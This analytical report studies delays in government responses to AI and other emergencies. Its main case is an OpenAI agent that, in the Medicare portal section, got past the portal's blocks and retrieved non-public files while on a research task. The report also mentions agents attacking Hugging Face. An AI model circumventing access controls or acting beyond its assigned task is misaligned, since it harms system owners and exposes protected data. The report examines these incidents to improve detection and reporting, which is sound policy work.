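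On the public evidence, the first day of the shutdown is easier to defend than the two and a half weeks that followed. Officials could not have repeated Amazon's work overnight. But Anthropic told them on the first evening that other models could find the same flaws, and checking that claim should not take weeks.

### Questions from Congress

House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask why he had imposed the controls and whether other companies should expect the same. Kessler answered some of these questions in testimony a month later, but did not say what evidence the government had or what standard it had applied.

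Five Democratic senators again sought answers on 3 August. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), they accepted that officials may have been responding to a real danger but called their approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked the administration nine questions, including which officials decide, under what legal authority, how a company can offer evidence or appeal, and how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They wanted an answer within 30 days, but it is unclear whether they got one.

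Agencies have also been slow to answer requests for records. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit, told a federal court on 1 September that neither BIS nor the Treasury had acknowledged its requests.

In November 2026 BIS issued new export rules, but they concern advanced chips and remote access to data centers' computing power. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the rules also remove a control on model weights that the previous administration created and the current one had said it would not enforce. An official who wanted to stop access to a model quickly would probably have to rely on another letter.

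## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, 2026

Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 reached a cabinet secretary within hours. About a week later, on 19 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, got into an Australian government website without permission, and the government did not hear of it for 83 days. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as opening web pages and running commands.)

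The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent was an internal model without the full safeguards of the company's public products. The portal blocked the agent, which then got around the restrictions and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the breach as minor.

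The delay therefore did little harm, as far as anyone knows, but it is unusually well documented. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline and gives clock times for several steps.

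### The company's delay and the government's

The table uses Australian Eastern Standard Time. "Waiting" means that nobody was working on the warning, or that it had not yet reached the people who needed it.

| Who knew or could have known | Period | Length | What happened | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 June, 4–5 a.m., to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody notices the access until OpenAI reviews old runs | Waiting, then checking |
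| OpenAI | 12 August to 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 29 days | The company gathers facts, then emails Services Australia | Checking and deciding |
| Government | 10 September, 2:42 a.m., to 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35.5 hours | The email sits unread | Waiting |
| Government | 11 to 14 September | About 3 days | Staff start to triage the email on Friday afternoon, and the weekend follows | Mostly waiting |
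| Government | 14 to 15 September | 1 to 2 days | Technicians confirm the vulnerability and work on repairs | Checking |
| Government | 15 to about 19 September | About 4 days | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber and AI bodies | Mostly waiting |
| Government | About 19 to 24 September | About 5 days | Officials prepare the public announcement | Checking and deciding |

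OpenAI accounted for 83 days of the delay and the government for 14. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the more common figure of 84 days for OpenAI, which is counted from 18 June, the American date of the access, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Using one country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

Services Australia was already repairing the portal on 14 September, 87 days after the access. The last ten days therefore did not delay that repair, which did not need the Prime Minister's approval. They could have mattered elsewhere, because OpenAI's review had also found activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Officials with a view of the whole government were better placed than Services Australia to ask whether other agencies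 had similar weaknesses.

### Why OpenAI waited

For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It began reviewing old training and evaluation runs only after some of its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. The Australian government had not noticed the access either. Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

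OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October why the company had waited another 29 days to contact the affected organizations. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

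Checking before reporting has some value, because a company that reported every suspicion on the day it arose would send out many false alarms. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, and it has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents it found. Some suspicious activity turns out to be less serious on inspection. The agents appear to have downloaded only public material from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where their attempts to get past the access controls failed. In Victoria, it is unclear how much of what they retrieved was meant to be accessible.

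After a month of checking, OpenAI sent Services Australia a five-paragraph email that was still incomplete and may have been inaccurate. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The two documents may use the word differently. Services Australia could have received partial information four weeks earlier.

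The agency also needed much less information than OpenAI was trying to gather. To start a repair, its staff only had to know which page was weak and roughly how. They could learn later why the model had behaved that way and what else it had touched, so the repair could have run in parallel with OpenAI's investigation.

The weakness stayed open in the meantime. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", which suggests other people could have found the same way in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a vulnerability after it was detected, and now take about ten hours. Even if his figure is only roughly right, 29 days is a long time to leave a system's owner uninformed.

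In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologizes for its response as well as for the access. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, OpenAI says it had meant to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon told the inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

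His later view is more convincing, at least for a private warning to a system's owner, because the sender can correct a mistake with a second email. Publication is riskier because it can alert attackers to a weakness before anyone has repaired it. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, which puts cases that affect other organizations on a "Slow Track". That may be sensible for informing the public, but it is no reason to delay telling the owner. A few days of checking after 12 August would still have been defensible, because the security team had recorded the incident by then but may not yet have understood it well.

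OpenAI also had a faster way to deliver the warning. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and did not raise the incident, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*. Amazon's chief executive had used the same kind of access in June. Altman may not have known about the breach. If so, the warning had still not reached him through OpenAI's escalation chain three weeks after the security team recorded it.

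### Inside the government

OpenAI's email arrived in an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and Gallagher said it was prone to hoaxes. They found the email 35.5 hours after it arrived. At the same time the day before, on the 10th, it had already been in the inbox for 11.5 hours, so staff either overlooked it that day or did not check at a regular time.

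The missed check on Thursday probably delayed the work by more than a day, and could have delayed it by three. The cybersecurity team found the email on Friday afternoon and began to validate it on Monday. If they had found it on Thursday afternoon, they could have started on Friday and might have finished before the weekend.

Services Australia also has a Cyber Security Operation Centre that works around the clock. Its analysts investigated the vulnerability through Monday night, so the agency had people who could handle such a warning at any hour. Some were presumably on duty at 2:42 a.m. on the 10th, but the email had gone to an inbox that another team checked once a day.

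On 15 September the cybersecurity team confirmed the vulnerability with the help of penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The same day Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency responsible for cybersecurity and electronic intelligence. Services Australia had waited for confirmation, as OpenAI had done on a larger scale. It could have told the Signals Directorate earlier that it was looking into an unconfirmed report. Garrett McDonald, who ran cybersecurity at Services Australia, had sent its other technology executives such an "initial heads-up" on Monday.

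The news took about four more days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the Australian AI Safety Institute. Services Australia already had proof that the vulnerability was real, so these offices did not need to wait for it. The agency may have handled the report as an ordinary vulnerability. OpenAI had written about a "security vulnerability" on a site that publishes statistics, and an agency receives many vulnerability reports that do not concern a prime minister. The technical routine worked well for repairing the portal, but it gave nobody an obvious reason to tell the AI Safety Institute that a company's model had broken into a government system on its own initiative.

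OpenAI had offered in the email to brief the agency and send supporting evidence. The Guardian reported, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, that Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Albanese announced it himself on 24 September, Australian time, at a press conference in New York while attending the United Nations General Assembly. Hindustan Times' *First-ever known AI hack of govt system* quotes him complaining that OpenAI had sent its notice to "just the public mailbox". The complaint is fair, but his government had set up that mailbox to receive warnings of this kind.

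### The Optus emails

A year earlier, a far more serious warning had gone to an Australian government inbox that nobody was reading. Around midnight on 18 September 2025, a routine upgrade at Optus, the country's second-largest mobile operator, cut off calls to triple zero, the emergency number, in several states. More than 600 calls failed to connect, and officials linked the failure to three deaths.

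Regulations required Optus to notify the federal communications department. Optus emailed at 2:45 p.m. that day, and again at 2:52 p.m. to say that service was back to normal and the problem might have affected about ten calls. Both emails went to an address the department had stopped using seven days before, according to SBS News' *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*. The department had warned companies weeks ahead of the change, but a senator asked why it had not set up an automatic reply on the old address. The telecommunications regulator told the department about the full impact by phone at around 3:30 p.m. on Friday, nearly 25 hours after the first email.

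A chronology based on when messages were sent can hide a failure like this. James Chisholm, the deputy secretary responsible for communications, told senators in his *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that Optus had notified the department at 2:45 p.m. on the Thursday. A senator accused him of misleading the hearing because he had not mentioned that the notification went to the wrong address. Most accounts likewise date OpenAI's notification to 10 September, although nobody at Services Australia read it until the 11th.

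Optus sent the emails to an old address, but a current one would have prevented the lost day only if Optus had described the outage accurately or the reader had phoned to ask for details. Optus also sent the emails to someone in the communications minister's office, who received them and did not pass them on to the department. The two emails described a minor outage, and companies regularly send such notices, so an official at the correct address would probably have treated them the same way.

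Optus did not know how bad the outage was, partly because of its own delays. Chisholm said the company had failed to escalate reports from customers and the industry ombudsman that emergency calls were not working. The first email to the department came more than 14 hours after the upgrade.

The Optus case also shows a risk in OpenAI's new approach. If AI companies report every incident immediately with partial information, officials will receive many reports that turn out to be unimportant, and they may start to skim them, as the minister's office apparently did. Companies could reduce this risk by stating in the first notice how serious the incident might be at worst, what they have not yet checked and when they will write again. In its second email, Optus instead gave a low number of failed calls and said the matter was over.

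### What a staffed contact point would have saved

If a duty officer had read OpenAI's email when it arrived and passed it straight to the operation centre, validation would have begun on Thursday 10 September instead of Monday 14 September. If validation had then taken as long as it really did, Services Australia would have confirmed the vulnerability on about 11 September and begun repairs, both four days earlier than it did. The agency could have removed this delay without hiring many people, because the operation centre already worked at night. It mainly needed a way to send credible warnings there automatically and filter out hoaxes. For example, it could have given AI developers a dedicated phone number or address.

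The one or two days of validation are harder to remove. The agency had to confirm that the email was genuine and that the weakness existed before it could make the right repair. More staff might have shortened this work, but most of the delay was structural.

Removing the four-day delay between confirmation and the news reaching the national bodies would have required a rule about whom to tell as well as a contact point. If the duty officer had also had a list of offices to notify of any incident involving an AI agent, the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute could have known by 11 September instead of about the 19th. With permission to pass on unconfirmed warnings, the officer could have told them on the 10th.

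Some of the five days before publication were probably necessary. The government wanted to know whether the agent had reached patients' records, and it had to decide what to tell the public. But it could have asked OpenAI for its evidence on the first day instead of the twelfth. The time this would have saved is hard to estimate, since OpenAI might not have had all the answers.

A perfect contact point would have brought the repair forward by only four of the 87 days. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the repair would have come about four weeks earlier, even if Services Australia had handled the email just as slowly. On these figures, faster notification by companies saves about seven times as much time as a better contact point.

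The comparison would change if companies reported breaches faster. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected organizations immediately. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company would have reported such a breach within days or sooner. Anthropic had found no Australian case, so this claim is untested. If a company discovered a breach within an hour and emailed the government within another hour, four days in an inbox would be nearly the whole delay. A contact point might also encourage companies to report earlier, since an engineer with incomplete evidence may find it easier to phone a duty officer than to write a formal notice.

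### What Australia has changed

Albanese ordered his department to carry out a rapid review with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and others. On 10 November he announced that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The government published the recommendations but not the findings or the review itself, so outsiders cannot check how the reviewers divided the blame for the delay.

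The third recommendation asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The recommendations create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, though some headlines announced that reporting would become compulsory. For now, companies decide for themselves whether to report. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* says the government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027 and create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose large penalties.

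UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* lists six duties the government is considering for AI companies, including notifying the government promptly of incidents and identifying and managing serious risks. The government also plans to issue national standards by the end of 2026, before the bill arrives. Albanese said these would specify a proper way to notify the government. The standards could fix the problem of the public inbox sooner than a new law, provided that someone monitors the address given in them. HeadTopics reports that the length of any deadline was still unclear in November.

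OpenAI has made some changes without waiting for a law. It has promised immediate notices and regular updates, is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and will monitor new models more closely during training. It also plans an Australian task force with independent experts to work on notification and coordination with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

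Under another recommendation, officials will consider a new offense of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm, which could discourage early reporting. The Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation into OpenAI, because nobody had formally reported a crime. A company that fears prosecution has more reason to let its lawyers establish the facts before it tells anyone. According to HotNews.ro, OpenAI's legal team had already helped write the email of 10 September. The government seems to have anticipated the problem, since companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. How useful that protection is will depend on whether it covers a first notice that later proves wrong.

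Parliament will also have to decide when a reporting deadline starts. If a three-day limit had run from the day OpenAI recorded the incident, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, when the company had records of what its agent had done but had not examined them. It could also discourage companies from looking for breaches, because the deadline would never start for a breach they did not find. A duty to monitor agents while they are running would address that delay, and the government could include one in its proposed requirement to identify serious risks.

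## What the cases have in common, and what each approval is worth

The repair of the Medicare portal needed no approval, yet it did not begin until 87 days after OpenAI's agent got in. In most of the seven cases, officials lost more time finding out what was happening, or telling the right person, than getting permission to act.

| Case | Slowest stage | Main source of the delay | What shortened it, or could have |
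|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missiles, 1962 | Detection, 27 of 36 days | Limits that senior officials put on spy flights | Looser rules on cloud and on the order of flights |
| Hijackings, 2001 | Notification, about 35 minutes for United 93 | A long escalation chain | A direct call to the military, like the one Boston made |
| Nuclear launch with land-based missiles | Interpretation, about 10 minutes | Radars cannot confirm a launch sooner | Planners prepared nearly everything else in advance |
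| Bank rescues, 2008 and 2023 | Execution, 25 of 43 days in 2008 | No ready method for spending the money | A standing law and a practiced routine, as in 2023 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Interpretation in Britain (most of February), execution in the United States (22 days to replace a faulty test) | Misplaced confidence in Britain, a laboratory without manufacturing procedures in the United States | Earlier attention from ministers, and permission for other laboratories to test |
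| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Reversal, 18 days | A new safeguard to build, and no published terms for restoring access | Standard terms and an expiry date |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Detection, up to 54 of 97 days | Nobody at OpenAI was checking what its agents had done | Monitoring agents while they run |

Authorization was not the slowest stage in any row, although in the United States the FDA's rule on laboratory tests may have delayed testing as much as the faulty kit did. The best-known delays were not the longest either. Kennedy's advisers argued for six of the 36 days in 1962, and the House's rejection of the bank rescue accounted for four of the 43 days in 2008.

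But approvals also slowed other stages. The U-2s missed the missiles in September 1962 partly because each flight needed permission, and in February 2020 American laboratories could not use their own tests for the virus until the FDA agreed. In both cases, officials had to decide whether to let people find out what was happening when they had the least evidence that the matter was urgent.

### Who decides when time is short

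Scholars have long expected a crisis to concentrate power in fewer hands. 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin's *Crisis Decision Making* (1993, reprinted in Arjen Boin's 2008 anthology *Crisis Management*) divides this "centralization thesis" into three claims: power moves from the usual offices to a few executives and their closest advisers, from local authorities to central government, and from parliament to the executive. Studies of international crises since the 1960s support the first claim especially well. The first claim also fits Kennedy's ExCom and the order against Claude Fable 5, which skipped the departments that review ordinary export licenses.

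't Hart and colleagues thought the thesis relied too heavily on crises of that kind, in which a president and his advisers face a foreign power. In domestic emergencies, they often found that power shifted to lower levels. In the early 1980s, a Dutch police commander who needed reinforcements during a riot was supposed to send a request through the mayor to the provincial governor, who would consult the Home Office. Instead, commanders called other forces directly and got formal permission afterwards, much as General Arnold planned to do when he launched fighters on 11 September.

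Overload can have the same effect. In December 1975, two days after South Moluccan militants took hostages on a Dutch train, sympathizers seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. The official plans called for a national approach led by the judicial authorities, but the ministers' crisis center was already under great pressure, so Amsterdam's mayor got a prominent role at the consulate.

Where power does stay at the top, people lower down may be unable to act. At a European soccer final in Brussels in 1985, police officers in the stands watched a confrontation between rival fans escalate for 25 minutes. They could not reach their commander, and the chain of command did not let them contact anyone above him. Thirty-nine people died in the panic that followed.

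't Hart and colleagues proposed that the response to a crisis depends mainly on three things: whether people are setting strategy or working on the front line, how rigid their organization was beforehand, and how much time they think they have. They expected agencies to put their differences aside when they think they have only minutes or hours, and to bargain harder when they think they have longer. The bank guarantee of 2023 fits this, since everyone wanted it settled before Monday, and so does the dispute in October 1962 over who should fly the U-2. They also expected that when time is very short, people on the front line of a rigid organization would freeze and those in a flexible one would improvise. 11 September counts against this, because air traffic controllers in Boston and Cleveland worked for the same agency under the same rules, but only Boston improvised. The article illustrates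 its hypotheses with well-chosen cases but does not test them.

A smaller group does not always defer to its most powerful member. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* describes an experiment with 40 teams, each made up of a leader, an expert and a member without power. Teams were more likely to name the expert as their most influential member when the expert was competent. This is mildly reassuring, although members of a laboratory team have no careers or budgets to protect.

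### The arithmetic of joint action

If a smaller group can act with fewer approvals, it matters how much delay the other approvals were causing. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic answer in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal program in Oakland, California. The program was meant to create permanent jobs for minorities by building an airport hangar and terminal. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that the money was available, local officials seemed to support the program and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the large number of approvals it needed from different participants.

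If each of n approvals comes through with probability p, and they are independent, the chance of getting them all is

p^n.

If the program needs 70 approvals and each is 99 percent likely, it has a 49 percent chance of getting them all. If each is 95 percent likely, the chance falls below 3 percent. With seven approvals at 90 percent each, failure is more likely than success. The program can fail even if nobody is set against it, because many small chances of refusal add up to a large one.

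Elinor Bowen objected in 1982 that officials usually deal with one another more than once. Hill and Hupe (2025), in *Implementing Public Policy*, explain that this makes cooperation much more likely than the formula implies. An official who is refused can ask again, or put several requests into one package. If every refused request gets a second hearing with the same chance of success, an approval rate of 90 percent becomes 99 percent, and the chance of getting all 70 approvals rises from about 1 in 1,600 to 49 percent. Combining the 70 approvals into ten packages, each with a 99 percent chance, would raise that chance to 90 percent.

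Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, also objected that nobody had an empirical basis for the probabilities and that the model described only one special case. For example, the guarantee for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors needed nine approvals. If each independently had a 90 percent chance, all nine would come through only 39 percent of the time, but officials got them in a day. The people approving it were looking at the same bank run and wanted much the same thing, so after the first few votes the rest were presumably easy to predict.

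Bowen's remedies work better in ordinary times than in an emergency, because a program manager in Oakland could ask again next month, but a controller tracking a hijacked plane could not wait that long.

The formula also leaves out requests that nobody makes. The CIA stopped asking for flights it expected its superiors to refuse, and some laboratories did not know they could apply to the FDA. If requiring approval discourages half of the people with a good case from applying, it prevents half of the useful actions even when the board approves every request, and the board's records would contain no refusals.

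### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

Pressman and Wildavsky's model counts every refusal as a failure, but sometimes a refusal prevents a mistake. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz allowed for both kinds of refusal in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984). In their model, reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. A project needs every reviewer's approval in a hierarchy, but only one reviewer's approval in a polyarchy. Their *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) added committees, in which a set number of members must agree.

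Suppose three officials review an emergency order, such as one to shut down a computer system. Each approves a warranted order with probability 0.9 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The last column of the table adds time, assuming that the officials start together, that each takes an hour on average to say yes, and that the chance of a pending answer arriving in the next minute stays the same however long the official has already taken.

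| Who must approve | Chance that a warranted order passes | Chance that an unwarranted order passes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, with no others involved | 0.900 | 0.200 | 60 minutes |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.008 | 110 minutes |
| Any two of three | 0.972 | 0.104 | 50 minutes |
| Any one of three | 0.999 | 0.488 | 20 minutes |

Requiring all three officials nearly eliminates false alarms, but it blocks more than a quarter of the orders that should go ahead. Letting any one approve almost never blocks a warranted order and passes nearly half of the unwarranted ones. Any two of three does better than a single official on both kinds of error. It is also slightly faster, since nobody has to wait for the slowest answer or for someone who is out of reach, as Defense Secretary Rumsfeld was on 11 September. (The gain in speed depends on answer times that vary. If every official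 took exactly an hour, all four rules would take an hour.)

The same numbers show what each extra approval is worth when everyone must agree. A second official stops 16 of every 100 unwarranted orders and blocks 9 of every 100 warranted ones. A third stops about 3 more unwarranted orders and blocks 8 more warranted ones. A fourth would stop fewer than one and block 7. Each added reviewer stops far fewer unwarranted orders than the one before, because earlier reviewers have already caught most of them, but blocks almost as many warranted ones.

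Which rule is best depends on how likely a real emergency is and how much each error costs. Let r be the chance that the alarm is real, M the cost of a missed alarm and F the cost of a false one. If a rule passes warranted orders with probability a and unwarranted ones with probability b, its expected cost is

r × M × (1 − a) + (1 − r) × F × b.

When one alarm in ten is real, the expected loss is 0.0271M + 0.0072F if all three officials must approve, and 0.0028M + 0.0936F if any two are enough. The two losses are equal when M is about 3.6 times F. Repeating the comparison for other cases gives the best rule for each range of M/F.

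| Chance that the alarm is real | All three must agree | Any two | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Below 39 | 39 to about 1,400 | Above about 1,400 |
| 1 in 10 | Below 3.6 | 3.6 to 128 | Above 128 |
| 1 in 2 | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 14 | Above 14 |

Requiring any two of three approvals is best over a wide range, which agrees with *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note that found pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies usually inefficient. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favor polyarchies were more plausible. But they were writing about economic projects, where a bad choice may lose only the money invested. A mistaken order to shoot down an airliner would kill the people aboard, so their conclusion doesn't apply to every emergency power.

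Making a measure easier to undo reduces F, and a lower F justifies fewer approvals, as with NORAD's rules for launching fighters. The order against Claude Fable 5 was reversible in principle, but lifting it took 18 days, which increased the harm done if the order was a false alarm. Requiring only one signature would have been easier to defend if the order had expired after two days unless officials renewed it.

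Adding members can reduce both errors at once. A majority of five such officials would pass a warranted order with probability 0.991 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.058, compared with 0.972 and 0.104 for a majority of three. The Moore-Shannon theorem, which is about machines, shows that a system of unreliable parts can be made completely reliable, but Sah (1991) points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that this takes an infinite number of parts. A government has a limited number of qualified reviewers, and as it added more of them it would have less reason to believe that their judgments were independent.

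### When reviewers share a mistake

If all three officials rely on the same report and always reach the same answer, three approvals are no better a check than one. Every approval rule then passes 90% of warranted orders and 20% of unwarranted ones, and the extra signatures only add delay.

Partial dependence is more realistic. Suppose the officials reach the same answer for the same reason in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. Requiring all three then passes an unwarranted order with probability

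0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104,

which is 13 times the original figure. It still blocks nearly a fifth of warranted orders. Requiring everyone to agree is most attractive as a protection against false alarms, and a shared source of error removes most of that protection.

In June 1980, officers caught the false missile warning by comparing their screens with one another and with data straight from the sensors. More officers would have made little difference if they had all been reading the same faulty display. Similarly, consulting another cabinet secretary before the order against Claude Fable 5 would have added little if that secretary had heard only Amazon's account. Having a laboratory try the bypass would have added much more, although testing takes time.

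*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) examines reliability at NASA, the American space agency, whose space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Heimann built on the work of Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration who had argued that redundancy, or overlap between units, can make an organization more reliable. The same trade-off applies to a launch. An unnecessary delay is expensive, but a mistaken launch can destroy the shuttle, so it makes sense to require everyone's approval.

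If everyone must approve a launch, anyone can stop it. Suppose three reviewers each independently object to a dangerous launch with probability 0.9 and to a safe one with probability 0.2. Together they would stop 99.9 percent of dangerous launches, but also 48.8 percent of safe ones. An agency with a schedule to keep would then be under pressure to discourage objections. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets advised against flying in the cold. Their managers withdrew the advice, and the officials who made the final decision did not hear about it. NASA had a long chain of approvals, but the officials at the top approved the launch without weighing the engineers' warning.

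The equivalence also applies to emergency measures. If a risky activity may continue only while all three people consent, any one of them can stop it at once. If it continues by default and all three must agree to stop it, one absent or doubtful person keeps it running. Officials can choose between these rules before a crisis, and the choice may matter more than how many people are involved.

### Why more staff cannot remove all the delay

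Approvals of either kind need evidence, which officials may have to combine from many places. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), by the economist Roy Radner, examines how quickly an organization can do this. A simplified version of his argument assumes that a person can merge two reports into one in a single step.

After one round of merging, a summary can contain at most two of the original reports. After two rounds it can contain four, and after k rounds 2^k. To combine N reports, an organization therefore needs at least

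log₂ N

rounds, however many people it employs. Sixty-four reports need six rounds, and about a thousand need ten. If each merge takes ten minutes, the shortest times for 64 reports are as follows.

| Staff | Rounds of merging | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 10 hours 30 minutes |
| 4 | 17 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 8 | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 16 | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 32 | 6 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 hour |

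Adding the first few people saves hours, but going from 16 to 32 saves only ten minutes, and adding more saves nothing. A standard form that cut each merge from ten minutes to five would halve every time in the table. Halving the number of reports would save a fully staffed office only one round.

The table also shows a drawback of centralization. If a leader insists on reading every report personally, the organization falls in the first row. 't Hart and colleagues noted that the number of messages rises sharply in a crisis, that many are sketchy or contradictory, and that small groups often lack the staff and a clear plan to handle them.

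The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes people can add reports together in any order, like numbers. In September 1962, staff had to compare each refugee's story with many others, which is slower than adding it to a total. But the limit applies only if the decision needs all the reports. On 11 September 2001, the Boston controller learned of the hijacking from one sentence spoken by a hijacker, and nobody had to wait for a national picture before calling the military. A trigger that depends on one reliable sign can avoid most of this delay, but it causes more false alarms.

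### Which approvals to drop, run in parallel or settle in advance

An approval is a good candidate to drop if the reviewer has no evidence beyond what the others already have and the measure is easy to undo. The request for a fighter escort in 2001 had to go through FAA headquarters and the office of the Secretary of Defense, although neither could see more of the plane than the controllers could, and a fighter launched by mistake could land again. The FDA's review of laboratory tests is a harder case because it checked for something the laboratories might have missed, as faulty tests later confirmed. Dropping the review for a limited time, and only for laboratories with a good record, would have kept F lower than dropping it for everyone.

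Some approvals serve purposes other than catching mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone wants the good projects and disagrees only about which ones they are. But a House member who voted against the bank rescue on principle was not making that kind of mistake, and a government could not remove that vote just by showing that it blocked a useful measure. A second approval can also make a promise harder to revoke, which mattered to investors in the Asian financial crisis.

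Reviewers who don't need one another's answers can work in parallel. If nine approvals average an hour each, they take about nine hours in sequence but about 2.8 hours if they all start together, under the same assumption about answer times as before. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve could both consider the guarantee on the same Sunday because neither needed the other's answer first.

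Parallel review takes up more of the reviewers' time, however, because everyone sees the cases that the first reviewers would have rejected. American duty officers held about seven missile-warning conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980, and a rule requiring everyone to review at once would have brought the president into all of them. Sequential review works better for common alarms that early reviewers can dismiss in minutes, and parallel review is better for the rare ones that remain.

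Officials can settle an approval before a crisis if it depends on a rule rather than on the facts of that crisis. Lawyers review the nuclear options years before anyone might use them, and in 1991 Congress decided that banks would pay for any losses from a systemic-risk guarantee. Seeking approval early also gives Bowen's remedies time to work, because an office that is refused in March can return in April with a narrower request.

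Officials can judge only during the crisis whether the facts meet the conditions of such an approval. For a measure they can't undo, the numbers above support adding at least one more reviewer, preferably one with a separate source of evidence. That reviewer can start at the same time as the others but can't finish until the evidence arrives, which takes about ten minutes for radar confirmation of a missile launch.

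## What governments have prepared for an AI emergency

American planners worked out who could order a nuclear launch long before one might have been needed. In December 2026, governments were still making such plans for an AI emergency. They had made the most progress on notification, for which several laws set deadlines. In the United States, the main proposal on authorization was still in a House committee.

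| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Stage it would shorten | Stage it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU | In force, except New York's, which starts on 1 January 2027 | Notification | Detection |
| Reporting system of the US Super Intelligence Force | Being designed | Notification | Authorization |
| US guidance on AI incidents | Published in October, voluntary | Detection and execution, inside companies | Authorization |
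| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Authorization and execution | Detection |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate, introduced in the House | Execution | Authorization |
| European Commission's powers over AI models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Authorization | Detection, mostly |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | In force | Authorization | Interpretation |

### Deadlines for telling the government

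California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets the limit at 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

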